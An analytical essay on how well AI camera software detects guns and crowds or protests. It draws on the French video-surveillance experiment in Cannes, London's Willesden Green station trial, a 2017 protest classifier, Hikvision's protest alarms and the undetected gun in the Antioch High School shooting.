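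Testing gun detectors on armed officers has an obvious weakness, because officers do not carry their weapons as an attacker would. A detector might miss every holstered pistol on a police belt and still catch one in an outstretched hand. Soldiers' rifles could make a detector look better than it is, because they are several times as long as a pistol and hang across the chest in plain view. A detector that finds all of them may still miss a handgun.

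### The rules of the French experiment

French towns had been buying video-analysis software for years before anyone settled whether they could lawfully use it. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, and the CNIL, the data protection authority, both considered that only a specific law could authorise its use. Parliament passed one on 19 May 2023, with the Olympic Games in mind.

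Article 10 of that law allowed the software as an experiment until 31 March 2025. Police and transport operators could use it only at sports, leisure and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and on the public transport serving those events. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use, for a month at most. The law banned facial recognition. The software could only draw attention to an event, and no decision about a person could be based on an alert alone.

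A decree of August 2023 listed eight kinds of event that the software could look for. One was "the presence or use of weapons", with no exception for weapons carried lawfully. Under that definition, an alert for a soldier's rifle is correct. The Comité d'évaluation nevertheless calls alerts of this kind "operational" false positives, giving the example of a railway worker doing his job on the tracks. It calls false positives "technical" when the software is wrong.

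The law also did not allow the footage to be collected as training data. The suppliers could change settings, such as the threshold or the part of the picture to analyse, but could not retrain a detector on its false alarms from the site.

Few buyers or suppliers wanted to try gun detection. The interior ministry knew the state of the art and made gun detection optional in the tender, while detecting intruders and dense crowds was compulsory. Wintics, which won the contracts for the Paris region and for public transport, declined to offer it because it did not consider its software good enough. Videtics, which won the south-east, did offer it. Cannes was the only town to join the experiment, so all the French trial's findings on guns come from one town and one supplier.

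The evaluation committee had one group of independent members, including two deputies, two senators and people chosen for their knowledge of data protection and digital technology, and another group from the services that used the software. Committee members visited control rooms and interviewed operators and suppliers, but the users supplied the figures, so the alarm counts from Cannes are the town's own. One independent member went to Cannes during the film festival and again in December. The committee adopted its evaluation protocol on 25 July 2024, two months after the festival had ended, so nobody planned the festival trial around the questions the committee later wanted to answer.

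### The film festival, May 2024

Local authorities said the cameras would help detect weapons, abandoned packages and people in distress, according to AFP's *AI cameras tested in Cannes ahead of Olympics* (2024), published two days before the opening. The town hall had been asking for the cameras since 2019.

Cannes has 997 surveillance cameras, most of which can turn. The software needs a fixed view, so the town picked 17 cameras that were fixed or could be locked in position. The software could not have detected a gun in front of any of the other 980. Videtics had only four days to adjust the settings, because a national police officer had to attend on the ministry's behalf each time.

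The trial ran from 14 to 26 May, day and night. One municipal police officer per shift sat at a dedicated computer in a room apart from the main control centre. The decree did not let the town's civilian camera operators do this work, although they knew the cameras best. The town would have preferred its police on the streets during the festival.

In those 13 days the software raised 37,194 alarms of all types. The officers processed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and intervene.

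The system raised 37,194 alarms in thirteen days, an average of one every 30 seconds, day and night. Each camera produced about 168 a day, or one every eight or nine minutes. Shifts lasted seven, eight or nine hours, and one person received about 950 alarms in a typical shift. The officers processed only some of the alarms, but even those averaged one every 44 seconds, assuming the officers took no breaks.

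Thirty seconds was little time to check a picture, because the alert did not mark the suspected weapon. The officer had to search the whole image of a festival crowd for something that was usually not there. If a proper check took one minute, 37,194 alarms would need 620 hours of work, but the trial lasted only 312 hours. Alarms presumably also came faster when the streets were full.

The officers left 11,555 alarms (31%) unprocessed. If an alarm raised by a real gun had been as likely as any other to go unprocessed, its chance of getting through review to police would have been at most 69%, even if the officers judged every alarm they reviewed correctly. They may have done better by reviewing weapon alarms first, but officers have little reason to do so when most of those alarms are also false.

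Stretching out an arm or scratching one's nose could set off a gun alert. Both gestures put the hand and arm roughly where they would be when aiming a pistol, so the software may have relied partly on posture. If so, posture can help the software avoid flagging a student holding a book, but it can also cause false alarms in a crowd where people wave and point at film stars.

The software also missed real guns. It raised no alert for some of the guns carried by police, particularly when they were flat against the body, and it did not detect those of soldiers on patrol. The Comité d'évaluation does not say how many armed officers passed the cameras, so recall cannot be calculated. Raising the confidence threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the software would have missed more guns. No threshold could fix both problems, because the software scored some harmless gestures higher than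 some guns.

The committee judged that only the detection of people entering closed areas and of movement in the wrong direction worked during the festival. But the people the software detected in closed areas were all security staff of the Palais des Festivals, where the films are shown, and were allowed to be there, just as the police were allowed to carry guns.

### Lower cameras and a higher threshold

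Cannes ran more trials in the second half of 2024, at the NRJ Music Awards, the marathon from Nice to Cannes, and the Christmas market. The market was the most useful because it ran daily from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. and lasted long enough to adjust the settings properly.

The town and Videtics changed several things at once. They chose cameras mounted lower, with a resolution that suited the software. They reworked the settings and raised the threshold for alerts to reduce the officers' workload. The officers got several screens so that they could do other tasks at the same time, and an electronic log replaced the earlier arrangements. Videtics set up an on-call service, and the ministry's representative was now a police officer who knew the town.

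Gun detection improved. The software now picked up the weapons of the soldiers of Operation Sentinelle, the army's standing anti-terrorist patrols, which it had missed in May. It also flagged children's toy pistols. The lower cameras are a more likely cause of the improvement than the higher threshold, which by itself could only have reduced the number of guns found. A lower camera is nearer to the gun, and from its angle the carrier's head and shoulders hide less of it. The committee also credits the better settings and easier relations with the supplier.

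A gun detector can reasonably flag a toy pistol, and most reviewers would rather see one than not. The software still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns, which is harder to excuse, and the number of false alarms remained significant. A strap across the chest resembles a rifle sling, so the strap errors may be related to the improvement in finding soldiers' rifles, though nobody tested this.

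Only one alert in all the Cannes trials led police to check something on site. At the Christmas market, the software reported a weapon near the fairground, and municipal officers found a katana, a Japanese sword, that somebody had won at a stall. Its blade was blunt, but it would be hard to tell that from a camera picture. Sending officers to check was sensible, but police cannot keep doing so when such alerts arrive every half a minute.

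Managers and officers told the committee that the higher threshold made the work bearable. No one knows how many more guns the software missed as a result. The committee would have liked the operators' own staff to test the software by staging events, such as leaving objects behind, starting small fires and entering closed areas. To test weapon detection, an officer could have spent an afternoon walking past the 17 cameras with an unloaded pistol, first against his body and then in his hand. A staged test might also have caught an error at the marathon, where the detection of people going the wrong way was set up in reverse and nobody corrected it until the race was over.

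The committee doubted that even a much better gun detector would be very useful. The software can find only visible guns, and by the time a gun is visible, only a very fast police response could prevent anything. Cannes was more hopeful and was thinking of districts with a drug trade, although the experiment did not cover them. The committee's objection seems too strong, since an attacker may cross a car park with a rifle in his hands before he fires, and a minute's warning can be enough to lock doors. But it does hold against any claim that detecting guns amounts to preventing shootings.

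French politicians read the results generously. The Sénat found them too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and an information report from the Assemblée nationale said it was too early for a verdict and supported an extension. For gun detection in particular, the evidence does seem thin.

Permission under the 2023 law ended on 31 March 2025, so any later use needs a new legal basis. In its report on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, the Assemblée nationale treats the experiment with algorithmic video surveillance as part of the Games' security plans.

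### Willesden Green station, 2022 to 2023

London had already held a staged test with an armed officer, which Cannes lacked. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, tried camera software at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. It wanted a small station with many passengers and few staff. From an initial list of 77 possible uses, it chose 11, ranging from counting passengers to detecting people on the track. Weapon detection came under crime and anti-social behaviour.

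The trial became widely known through its alert totals. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* repeats Matt Burgess's report for WIRED, based on public records, that the system issued more than 44,000 alerts, 19,000 of which went to station staff in real time. Both figures appear in the source document, TfL's redacted *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* ("PoC" stands for proof of concept). The software automatically marked another 25,000 alerts as acknowledged. Most of the alerts withheld from staff concerned fare evasion, because TfL and the trade unions feared that staff who confronted fare dodgers might be attacked.

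Staff received an average of 55 alerts a day on a tablet fixed next to the office computer. The supervisor looked at the picture and marked the alert "valid (action required)", "invalid", or "valid (no action required)". The last option was meant for cases such as an employee in a closed area, but it would also suit an alert triggered by a police officer's gun. With these three options, an organisation can calculate both the share of alerts that were technically correct and the share that required action.

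Supervisors acknowledged over 60% of the alerts they received, though TfL's document gives less detail on how their answers were divided. At first, some responded hours or even days later, which distorted the average response times, so TfL had the system close any alert that nobody had answered within an hour. An alert logged as closed may therefore be one that nobody saw.

| | Cannes film festival | Willesden Green |
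|---|---|---|
| Cameras analysed | 17 | 24 |
| Alerts to staff per day | about 2,860 | 55 |
| Alerts to staff per camera per day | about 168 | about 2 |
| Share that staff handled | 69% | over 60% |

The number of cameras at Willesden Green comes from a passage on technical faults, because the document redacts the total elsewhere. The London alerts also include some that TfL triggered deliberately during tests. Even so, it is surprising that the London supervisors, with about a fiftieth of the load, handled no larger a share of their alerts than the officers in Cannes. The number of alerts is evidently only one reason why people leave them unanswered. The officers in Cannes had a shift set aside for the task. The London supervisors also had a station to run, TfL had agreed with the unions that using the system was voluntary, and some supervisors did not want to use it at all. Acknowledgements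 there declined in the later months.

Authorised people caused much of the trouble here too. The software sent a little over 7,000 alerts about unauthorised access, mostly for the gates at the ends of the platforms. When a train terminated at Willesden Green, the driver walked through one of these gates, and the software correctly reported a person each time. TfL's design principles said the software could distinguish staff from customers, but it sent these alerts anyway. TfL eventually stopped monitoring one of the gates, which removed the useless alerts but meant that a trespasser could have used that gate unnoticed.

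TfL dealt with several other floods of alerts in the same way. Litter detection was very accurate, but it annoyed staff so much that TfL turned it off. TfL also gave up on detecting bicycles and electric scooters, because the software confused adults' scooters with children's and couldn't tell a bicycle that should have been folded from an ordinary one. At the ticket gates, the software flagged parents closely followed by a child, so TfL set it to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. These decisions were reasonable, since missing a discarded newspaper or an unpaid fare does little harm. But they show that even correct alerts tend to be turned off when the people who receive them have no use for them. At a station with regular armed patrols, the same reasoning could easily lead the operator to turn off gun detection.

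The weapons test took place outside opening hours. A firearms officer from the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, carried a machete and a handgun around the station while the software ran. TfL writes that it was pleased with the results, given the quality of the images. The images were poor because the station's analogue cameras were about 20 years old.

The software raised six weapon alerts during the whole trial. TfL's totals include alerts from staged tests, and it reports no other weapon alerts or incidents, so all six presumably came from the officer. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of times he showed a weapon to a camera. The conditions made detection easier, because the station had no passengers to block the view and the officer was cooperating. TfL also used staged scenes both to train and to test its detection models, so it may have tested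 the software on the same officer, weapons and platforms it had used for training.

If all six were staged, the software went through months of ordinary traffic without a false weapon alert, whereas in Cannes a raised hand could be enough to trigger one. Willesden Green had a separate alert for raised hands. TfL had wanted to detect aggression but lacked the training data. It chose "arms raised" instead, partly so that a member of staff who felt threatened could call for help by lifting both arms. This produced 66 alerts, including tests, in a period with no reported violence against staff. Having a separate alert for the gesture may have prevented some false weapon alerts.

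A detector may also raise no alerts because it misses weapons, and the London trial had little chance of revealing this. Most British police officers carry no gun, so an outer London station gets few of the armed patrols that happened to test the software in Cannes. TfL did look for misses in another part of the trial. Its staff watched hours of recordings, noted each fare dodger the software had missed, and used these cases to improve it, after which fare-evasion alerts rose sharply. This was feasible because people dodge fares at Willesden Green every day, but guns are too rare there for staff to do the same.

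Equipment faults make a lack of alerts still harder to interpret. In the early months a graphics processor failed, and another time the system was offline for several days because the SIM card in its router ran out of data. TfL noticed the failed processor when expected alerts did not appear. Nobody expects weapon alerts, so their absence could mean either that the station is safe or that the system has failed. TfL later added reports that show whether each camera is online and how many frames a second the software receives. These would reveal a broken processor, but not a detector that receives every frame and fails to recognise a pistol. To check for that, someone has to carry a weapon past the cameras again from time to time, after warning the police and the supervisor on duty.

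## Detecting crowds and protests

A protest detector is harder to check than a gun detector. A tester can carry a pistol past a camera, and everyone will agree that the pistol was there. But a gathering is a protest because of the purpose of the people in it, which a camera cannot film. Software has to infer that purpose from visible signs, such as the density of the crowd, its movement, banners and the presence of police.

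Crowd density and flow don't distinguish a protest from other gatherings. If 300 people walk at one metre a second along a 100-metre stretch of a street ten metres wide, the density is 300 ÷ (100 × 10) = 0.3 people per square metre, and three people pass a lamp post each second. Both figures are the same whether the people are marching against a pension reform, following a carnival band or walking to a football match. If they all stop, the density stays the same and the flow falls to zero, whether they are holding a silent vigil or queuing for a concert.

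| Sign in the picture | Seen without a protest | Protest that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense crowd | Station entrance after a match | Picket of a dozen workers |
| Movement in one direction | Carnival parade | Sit-in |
| Banners and flags | Football supporters | Silent vigil |
| Police | State visit | March that nobody announced |

Annotators, the people who label pictures for training and testing, may disagree about a gathering even when they can see it clearly. A Pride parade is both a celebration and a demonstration. Football supporters may unfurl a banner against the club's owner, and somebody at the edge of a march may be taking part or waiting to cross the road. A sharper picture usually settles a disagreement about a gun, but it doesn't help when annotators use the word "protest" differently.

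Calculating precision and recall means assuming that every picture has a right answer. If two careful annotators disagree about one picture in ten, software that exactly reproduces the first annotator's labels will be 90% accurate when scored against the second's.

### Crowd alerts in the French trial

The French experiment did not raise the question of a crowd's purpose, because the law limited it to sporting, recreational and cultural events and so excluded protests. The software looked for excessive crowd density and for "crowd movement", meaning a sudden rush.

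To measure density, the software counts the people in a zone marked on the picture and compares the count with a threshold. Operators often chose a strict one, such as more than ten people at over five per square metre. At that density each person has a square of ground about 45 centimetres on a side. The Comité d'évaluation gives these counts:

| Operator and event | Density alerts | Of these, false | Crowd-movement alerts |
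|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 0 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannes, film festival | 0 | – | 0 |

Nearly nine in ten density alerts were correct for RATP and the police. SNCF reports 100% precision, but this is based on only five alerts, and getting all five right would not be surprising even if the true precision were 60%.

RATP counted only one of the 305 correct alerts as operationally relevant, so precision is 88% if all the correct alerts count as successes and 0.3% if only that one does. Crowds tend to form at the exits of events and near ticket sales points. Staff already work there, and the committee thought these staff would have reacted to a dangerous crowd without an alert. An alert can also reveal a broken ticket machine or an obstacle, but the committee considered this a matter of running the railway rather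 than of safety, and the law allowed the software only for safety.

The police figures are harder to interpret. The police reported 431 alerts of all kinds during the Paralympics and said 55 had led the command room to take action. Yet the committee reports only one police intervention on the ground, for an intrusion, and says no density alert required one. "Action" presumably included smaller steps, such as looking through another camera.

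The density software also had trouble counting people who stood very close together, especially in the police tests, where cameras were high up. It also did worse when a camera was too near the crowd to show whole bodies. Undercounting is most harmful in dense crowds, where it can prevent an alert. If six people stand on each square metre and the software counts three out of four, it measures a density of 4.5 people per square metre and raises no alert at a threshold of five.

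A camera must also point at the right place. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon, a large Paris station, on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked whether the software had missed a dangerous density. It concluded that none of the cameras set up for this purpose could have detected one, given their fields of view and what was in front of them. By the usual definition the detector made no mistake, but these cameras would still have missed a crush.

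Crowd movement proved harder to define. The software sometimes flagged groups of people walking unhurriedly in the same direction. RATP set the required speed so high that it received only one alert before the Olympics, at a Taylor Swift concert, and none during them. SNCF ran the analysis on 100 video streams during the Games and also received none. With such strict settings, a lack of alerts may mean either that no crowd ran or that the software missed one that did. RATP wanted to run simulations with the supplier to find out, but the ministry's centralised procedure gave it no direct access to the company.

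The committee's report lists crowd movement among the uses with broadly satisfactory performance, but two pages later calls the results uncertain. The later assessment fits the evidence better. The Paris police also rated this use satisfactory, but they had only two alerts to judge it by at the Paralympics.

### A protest classifier from 2017

Density software does not identify why people have gathered. In *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images*, Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo (2017) aimed to recognise protests specifically. They wanted to help political scientists compare protests in different countries using pictures on Twitter, and did not design or test their system for surveillance cameras.

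The researchers started with 10,000 pictures from a web search for terms such as "protest", "riot" and "demonstration" and the names of well-known protests. For contrast, they searched for "concert" and "stadium". They trained a rough classifier on the results, ran it on random tweets with a location, and kept only the pictures that scored above a threshold. This brought in many "hard negatives", pictures that look like protests but aren't, such as flash mobs. The final collection had 40,764 pictures, and human annotators judged that 11,659 of them showed a protest.

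The hard negatives make the test harder, but the filter makes it easier by excluding some protests. A protest that looked nothing like those in the web search would have scored low and never reached the annotators, so it could not count as a miss in the final test.

The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two of them judged whether each picture showed a protest or protesters, and a third decided if they disagreed. Won and colleagues treat this as an objective question and do not report how often the first two disagreed. A picture that split the annotators two to one gets the same label as one on which the first two agreed, so the labels don't show which cases were doubtful.

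Annotators also marked ten visible features in each protest picture, including signs, flags, fire or smoke, police or troops, children, and groups of more than about 20 or 100 people. A sign appeared in 83% of the protest pictures and police or troops in 7%. A quarter showed more than about 100 people, so a system that detected only crowds that large would have missed most of the protest pictures.

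To score violence, the researchers put together 58,295 pairs of protest pictures and asked ten people, for each pair, which picture looked more violent. They then used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns such choices into a strength for each picture:

chance that people choose A over B = a ÷ (a + b)

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two pictures. If nine people in ten choose A, then *a* is nine times *b*. The model finds the strengths that best fit all the choices together, and the researchers scaled the results from 0 to 1. The score is relative, so a picture near the top looked more violent than most others in the collection. It does not show that anyone in the picture was hurt or broke the law.

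The classifier is a 50-layer neural network. It takes the whole picture, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, and gives 16 scores at once: one for protest, one for violence, ten for the visible features and four for emotions such as anger. The lettering on most banners is illegible at that size, so the network can hardly have relied on it.

Won and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the pictures and tested it on the rest. For protests it reached an AUC of 0.969, which means that a randomly chosen protest picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-protest picture about 97% of the time. The AUC was 0.984 for fire, 0.921 for police and 0.813 for children. The network's violence scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the annotators' scores, close to the maximum of about 0.91 that a standard formula gives for a perfect predictor of the annotators' average opinion. The maximum is below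 1 because the annotators were inconsistent. Scores from two random halves of them correlated at 0.716.

As with gun detectors, a larger share of alerts are false when protests are rare. An AUC of 0.969 is consistent with a detector that finds 90% of protest pictures and wrongly flags about 9% of the others. In this collection, where 29% of the pictures show a protest, about four in five of that detector's alerts would be correct. If only one picture in a thousand showed a protest, about one in a hundred alerts would be correct.

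The scores would probably also be lower on footage from street cameras. People post photographs that show what they want others to notice, often a banner seen from the front, while a fixed camera films the same march from above, from behind and after dark. The researchers also divided their pictures at random, so photographs of one march could be in both the training and test sets.

The violence score could also mislead police who use it. Annotators tended to give higher violence scores to pictures with police or troops (a correlation of 0.37) or fire (0.57), and lower scores to pictures with signs (−0.48). The link with police is natural because they attend violent protests. But if the network has learned this link, sending officers to a peaceful march could raise its violence score even if the marchers' behavior didn't change. A control room that used the score to decide where to send more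 officers would then be reacting partly to its own earlier decision.

Predicted violence was also slightly higher in pictures with faces that a second network classified as Black (a correlation of 0.19) and slightly lower in pictures with faces it classified as white (−0.17). Won and colleagues suggest that some groups may have taken part in more violent protests, or that the level of violence differed between events for reasons unrelated to who attended. Annotators may also have judged the same behaviour as more violent when Black people were taking part. The study can't separate these explanations, and a police force would need to rule out annotator bias before using such a score.

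The network had particular difficulty with symbolic gestures. In a "die-in", a form of protest used by Black Lives Matter, people lie on the ground and pretend to be dead. The researchers think the network may have treated these protesters as wounded, since some pictures in the collection showed people who really were.

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2017. The Comité d'évaluation noted in January 2025 that new surveillance tools seemed to be moving towards language models combined with vision-language models, which it expected to perform very well but to be difficult to regulate. A model that can read banners should be better at distinguishing a march from a carnival, though someone would still have to decide whether a Pride parade counts as a protest. Sorting gatherings by what people have written on their banners would also be more intrusive than counting heads.

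### Protest alarms in Hikvision's software

In December 2022 the surveillance research firm IPVM alerted the *Guardian* to technical documents on the website of Hikvision, a large Chinese camera manufacturer. The documents indicated that Chinese police could set up alarms for protest activity on one of the company's software platforms, according to *China*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the newspaper's report. One alarm was for "unlawful assembly, procession, demonstration". Others covered crowds that disturb public order and people who threaten to petition, which in China means taking a grievance to the authorities. The same list included gambling and fire hazards. The website also listed alarms for "religion" and for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement. Hikvision declined to comment.

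According to heise online's *China*, the software automatically alerts police to protests. ForkLog's *Media* describes the alarms more cautiously, noting that the technical document did not explain exactly how they worked.

The caution seems right, because some of the categories could hardly be identified from video alone. A camera can show that a crowd has gathered, but whether the assembly is unlawful depends on the law and on whether the authorities have allowed it. A threat to petition may not be visible. An officer might select these categories by hand when recording an incident, or the software might detect a dense crowd and attach a label the police had chosen in advance. In the second case, a reviewer would receive an alert with the gathering already labelled as unlawful.

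A list of alarm names also doesn't show how accurate the alarms are. To measure that, somebody would first have to accept the police's definition of an unlawful gathering, then compare the alarms with the gatherings that took place.

### Police attention and crowd safety

A false protest alert can send police to people who aren't protesting, such as supporters walking to a match or a queue outside a food bank. Officers who arrive expecting disorder may question people or move them on for no reason. Human review can prevent much of this, since a person can usually tell a queue from a march.

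Even a correct alert can burden lawful assembly, so improving accuracy does not resolve this objection. When a reviewer correctly confirms that a crowd is protesting, police may go to a peaceful gathering that nobody had complained about. Higher recall adds to the burden. A detector that never made a mistake would alert police to every picket and vigil within view of a camera, and some people might stay home as a result.

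Lawyers call this deterrence a "chilling effect". The Comité d'évaluation looked for one in the French trial and found no sign that the software had discouraged people from moving about or encouraged them to. This is weak evidence about protests, because people going to a concert have little reason to fear being noticed. The committee also points out that software that identifies nobody can still lead to surveillance of individuals, because an operator who receives an alert can follow a person by eye from one camera to the next.

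Some French users would like to extend the software to demonstrations. Paris police officers told the committee that it might help with public-order policing, for instance when a march suddenly changes direction. RATP staff wanted permission to use it beyond sporting and cultural events.

In February 2026 a critic of the software told deputies that the experiment had been extended to March 2027 despite the uncertain results for crowd movement (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026*, 2026). The speaker also cited objections from La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 37 other organisations. An amendment put to the Assemblée nationale would continue the experiment until the end of 2030 for the same purposes. But the record of the Sénat (2026) for 20 May lists an article on both "prolonging" and "widening the scope" of the experiment, and the article's title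 does not make clear whether demonstrations would be included.

A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) claimed that some towns were already using such software unlawfully, and objected to private companies' algorithms playing a part in public-order policing. The speaker was a political opponent, but the Comité d'évaluation had also received indications that some local authorities were continuing to use unlawful systems.

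There is still a good case for detecting dangerous crowds. The national risk analysis before the Games ranked dense crowds, which can surge if something goes wrong, among the most critical risks. After security problems at the Champions League football final in May 2022, both a government report and a Sénat inquiry recommended allowing software that counts people and detects crowd movements. People at the back of a crowd often can't see that those at the front have no room left, so they keep moving forward. A camera above them may show the danger in time to open a gate or stop more people from coming in. A density alarm could also help protect protesters from being crushed.

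A crowd-density alarm works without information about why people have gathered, and its threshold largely determines what it will be used for. A threshold of five people per square metre would not detect the march described at the start of this section, which had a density of 0.3. If someone lowered the threshold to 0.2, the same software would report the march, the carnival and the football supporters alike. It also matters who receives the alert, since a steward can relieve a crush without considering why people are there. In the French trial, SNCF's operators could not change the zones that the software analysed unless a representative of the interior ministry was present. The operators found this inconvenient and asked for more freedom, but such a rule makes it harder to quietly turn a crowd-safety alarm into an alarm for gatherings.

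## Antioch High School: a gun the cameras missed

On the morning of 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old girl and wounded another student before killing himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running on some of the school's cameras but raised no alert for his pistol.

The shooter fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria, according to the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department's *Antioch High School Shooting Case Investigative Update*. Just before that, he was in a nearby restroom, where schools don't install cameras.

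### Where the software was running

According to Omnilert's website, the district had agreed in 2023 to pay up to $1.05 million for a "brandished weapon detection" feature on more than 1,300 cameras across its schools. The price included servers and human review of the alerts. "Brandished" means held in the open, so the district knew the feature would not find hidden guns.

The most detailed account of the cameras is a statement by Omnilert, which WPLN News printed in full in *He survived the Antioch High shooting* after the wounded student sued the company. Omnilert said that about a quarter of the school's cameras ran its software. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room from where the shooting began. The company believed the shooter kept the pistol hidden until the shooting began.

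The district explained the miss differently. The lawsuit quotes its spokesman, Sean Braisted, as saying the attacker "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He was vaguer in an email to CNN, blaming the attacker's "position and location relative to our cameras", as Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*.

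No software could have found the gun if the camera pointed elsewhere, but a better detector or a sharper picture might have been enough if the camera filmed the pistol from too far away. Distance is a plausible explanation because a cafeteria can easily be 20 metres across, and at that range a pistol is about 10 pixels long in a wide-angle camera's picture.

Each side has a reason to prefer its own account. Omnilert is defending a lawsuit and blames the district's choice of cameras. The district chose those cameras, and its explanation, "not close enough", implies that the fault lay in the product's limits. Omnilert's account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and Braisted's vaguer wording is compatible with it. Only the recording from the cafeteria camera could show whether it is correct.

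In 2026 Omnilert's Blake Mitchell worded the explanation slightly differently for Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. He wrote that there were cameras at the location, but nobody brandished the weapon in view of those running gun detection. His wording does not rule out that another cafeteria camera filmed the pistol clearly and sent the footage only to a recorder.

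### The alerts for police officers

Early news reports also said that the system detected guns that day, but only those of responding officers. Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* attributes this to Braisted, citing a local television station. Techdirt's *Gun Detection Tech Fails To Detect Gun, Prevent School Shooting* quotes another station that also cited a district spokesman, so the two reports count as one source. Omnilert has since confirmed the alerts and says they came from several cameras, including the one in the cafeteria.

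If this is right, the cafeteria camera was sending video and the software was analysing it within minutes of the shooting. That would rule out explanations such as a camera that had dropped off the network or a failed processor like the one at Willesden Green.

The alerts show that the system could identify some weapons. Omnilert goes further and says they show it was "fully functional and capable of identifying weapons". But the officers may have been nearer to the camera than the shooter, held their guns in view for longer or carried bigger ones. The company also hasn't said how many drawn guns passed its cameras without an alert. The alerts fit both explanations of the miss equally well, because the officers could have walked into the camera's view or come closer to it.

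### Which link failed

According to Omnilert, the system failed at the first step because no enabled camera had the gun in view. If so, neither a better detector nor a faster reviewer could have helped. According to the district, the detector failed. Neither account attributes the failure to the reviewer, who had nothing to review until the police arrived.

A gun can go undetected in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

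| What happened to the gun | Counted as a miss in the detector's recall? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed hidden in a bag or under clothing | No | Searches or scanners at the entrance |
| It was in the open, but not in view of an enabled camera | No | Software on more cameras, or cameras pointed elsewhere |
| An enabled camera had it in view, but the detector failed | Yes | A better detector, a sharper picture or a lower threshold |

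According to Omnilert, the system missed the gun at Antioch because it was hidden at first and then not in good view of the cameras. Neither problem would lower an accuracy figure measured on pictures of visible guns.

A school's real protection can be far lower than such a figure. In an invented example, attackers bring guns into schools 100 times. In 50 cases the gun stays hidden until an alert would be too late to help, in 30 it comes out where no enabled camera is pointing, and in 20 an enabled camera has it in view in time. A detector with 90% recall would then give a useful alert in 18 of the 100 cases, and the company selling it could truthfully advertise 90%.

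There is a decent argument for measuring the detector only on guns visible to the cameras, since a gun out of view doesn't test the software. But the resulting figure is misleading if a school board reads it as the chance of being warned. A company can also classify some failed detections as poor coverage. If it specifies a minimum size for the gun in the picture, as ZeroEyes does, a pistol on the far side of a cafeteria falls outside the specification, and the company can leave it out of the count.

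Dave Fraser, Omnilert's chief executive, told Gizmodo that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized", and he may well have been right. The dispute is about whether buyers should have expected more. The lawsuit, filed on 1 May 2026, alleges that Omnilert advertised "unparalleled reliability" and the detection of firearms "before a shot is fired", and that it removed some of its stronger claims after the shooting.

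Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), a lawyer's column, describes the claims, which roughly match the kinds of misses. The defective design claim concerns the detector, while a negligence claim against System Integrations, which installed the software, concerns how the cameras were configured and positioned. The columnist thinks the most important claim may be that Omnilert failed to warn schools how much the product depends on camera placement, lighting and distance, because that claim could succeed even if the software worked as designed. These are allegations, and Omnilert denies any malfunction.

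### Seventeen seconds

Fraser told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and sends a picture and a short video for a person to check. In most cases, he said, an emergency response begins less than 20 seconds after detection. Even if the pistol had been in plain view of an enabled camera as soon as the student walked in, a response that began a full 20 seconds later would have come three seconds after the last shot.

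Undark reports a faster time claimed for this kind of system, under five seconds from capturing the image to sending officers. That would have left 12 seconds of the attack. A person running at five metres a second covers 60 metres in that time, so to arrive before the attack ended, an officer would have had to be within that distance and start running the instant the message arrived. The school had two police officers on duty. They were in other parts of the campus and reached the cafeteria after the shooting had ended, according to Axios' *Two killed in shooting at Antioch High School, including the shooter* (2025).

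Adrienne Battle, the director of Nashville's schools, made a similar point to the school board the following week, according to Tennessee Firefly's *Antioch High School students taking part in metal detection pilot program*. She said less than two minutes had passed between the gun coming out and the officers' response, so an alert "likely wouldn't have made a difference". She seems right about the shots themselves, though the 17 seconds are stronger evidence for that than her two minutes.

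Even a detector that never missed a visible gun, running on every camera in the building, would have had nothing to detect before the cafeteria if the pistol stayed hidden until then. Once the pistol was out, an alert could have given the officers the exact room and a picture of the attacker, and perhaps brought them there sooner. Automatic locks might have kept out the students who were just arriving for lunch. The people already in the room would have gained very little, because they could see and hear the danger themselves.

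Gunfire in a full cafeteria alerts people without any software. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, said he had "never seen a school shooting where there was a lack of notification" (quoted in Landymore, *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*). That is a good objection to paying for software that only reports a shooting already in progress, but it has less force against software that reports a gun before the first shot, if the gun is visible then.

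Braisted said that Omnilert's software "would have been activated" in attacks where an intruder comes from outside or walks the halls with the gun in hand. He gave the example of the Covenant School, a private school about ten miles from Antioch, where six people were killed in March 2023. Nobody has tested his claim, but the software could well give a useful warning when a gun is carried openly that far.

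Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that such systems have "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting, because most attackers take the gun out only shortly before using it. That reason fits Antioch closely, since the school lets students in every morning and a student doesn't need to carry a gun openly to enter. But "zero chance" goes too far for an attack like the one Braisted describes.

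### Scanners and more cameras

Within a week, the district began testing scanners from Evolv at Antioch's entrance. Students walk between two posts, and if the system detects something suspicious, it puts a red box on their picture to show staff where to search. Unlike a camera, the scanner can find a gun inside a bag. Because it is at the entrance, staff can also stop someone before he reaches a crowded room.

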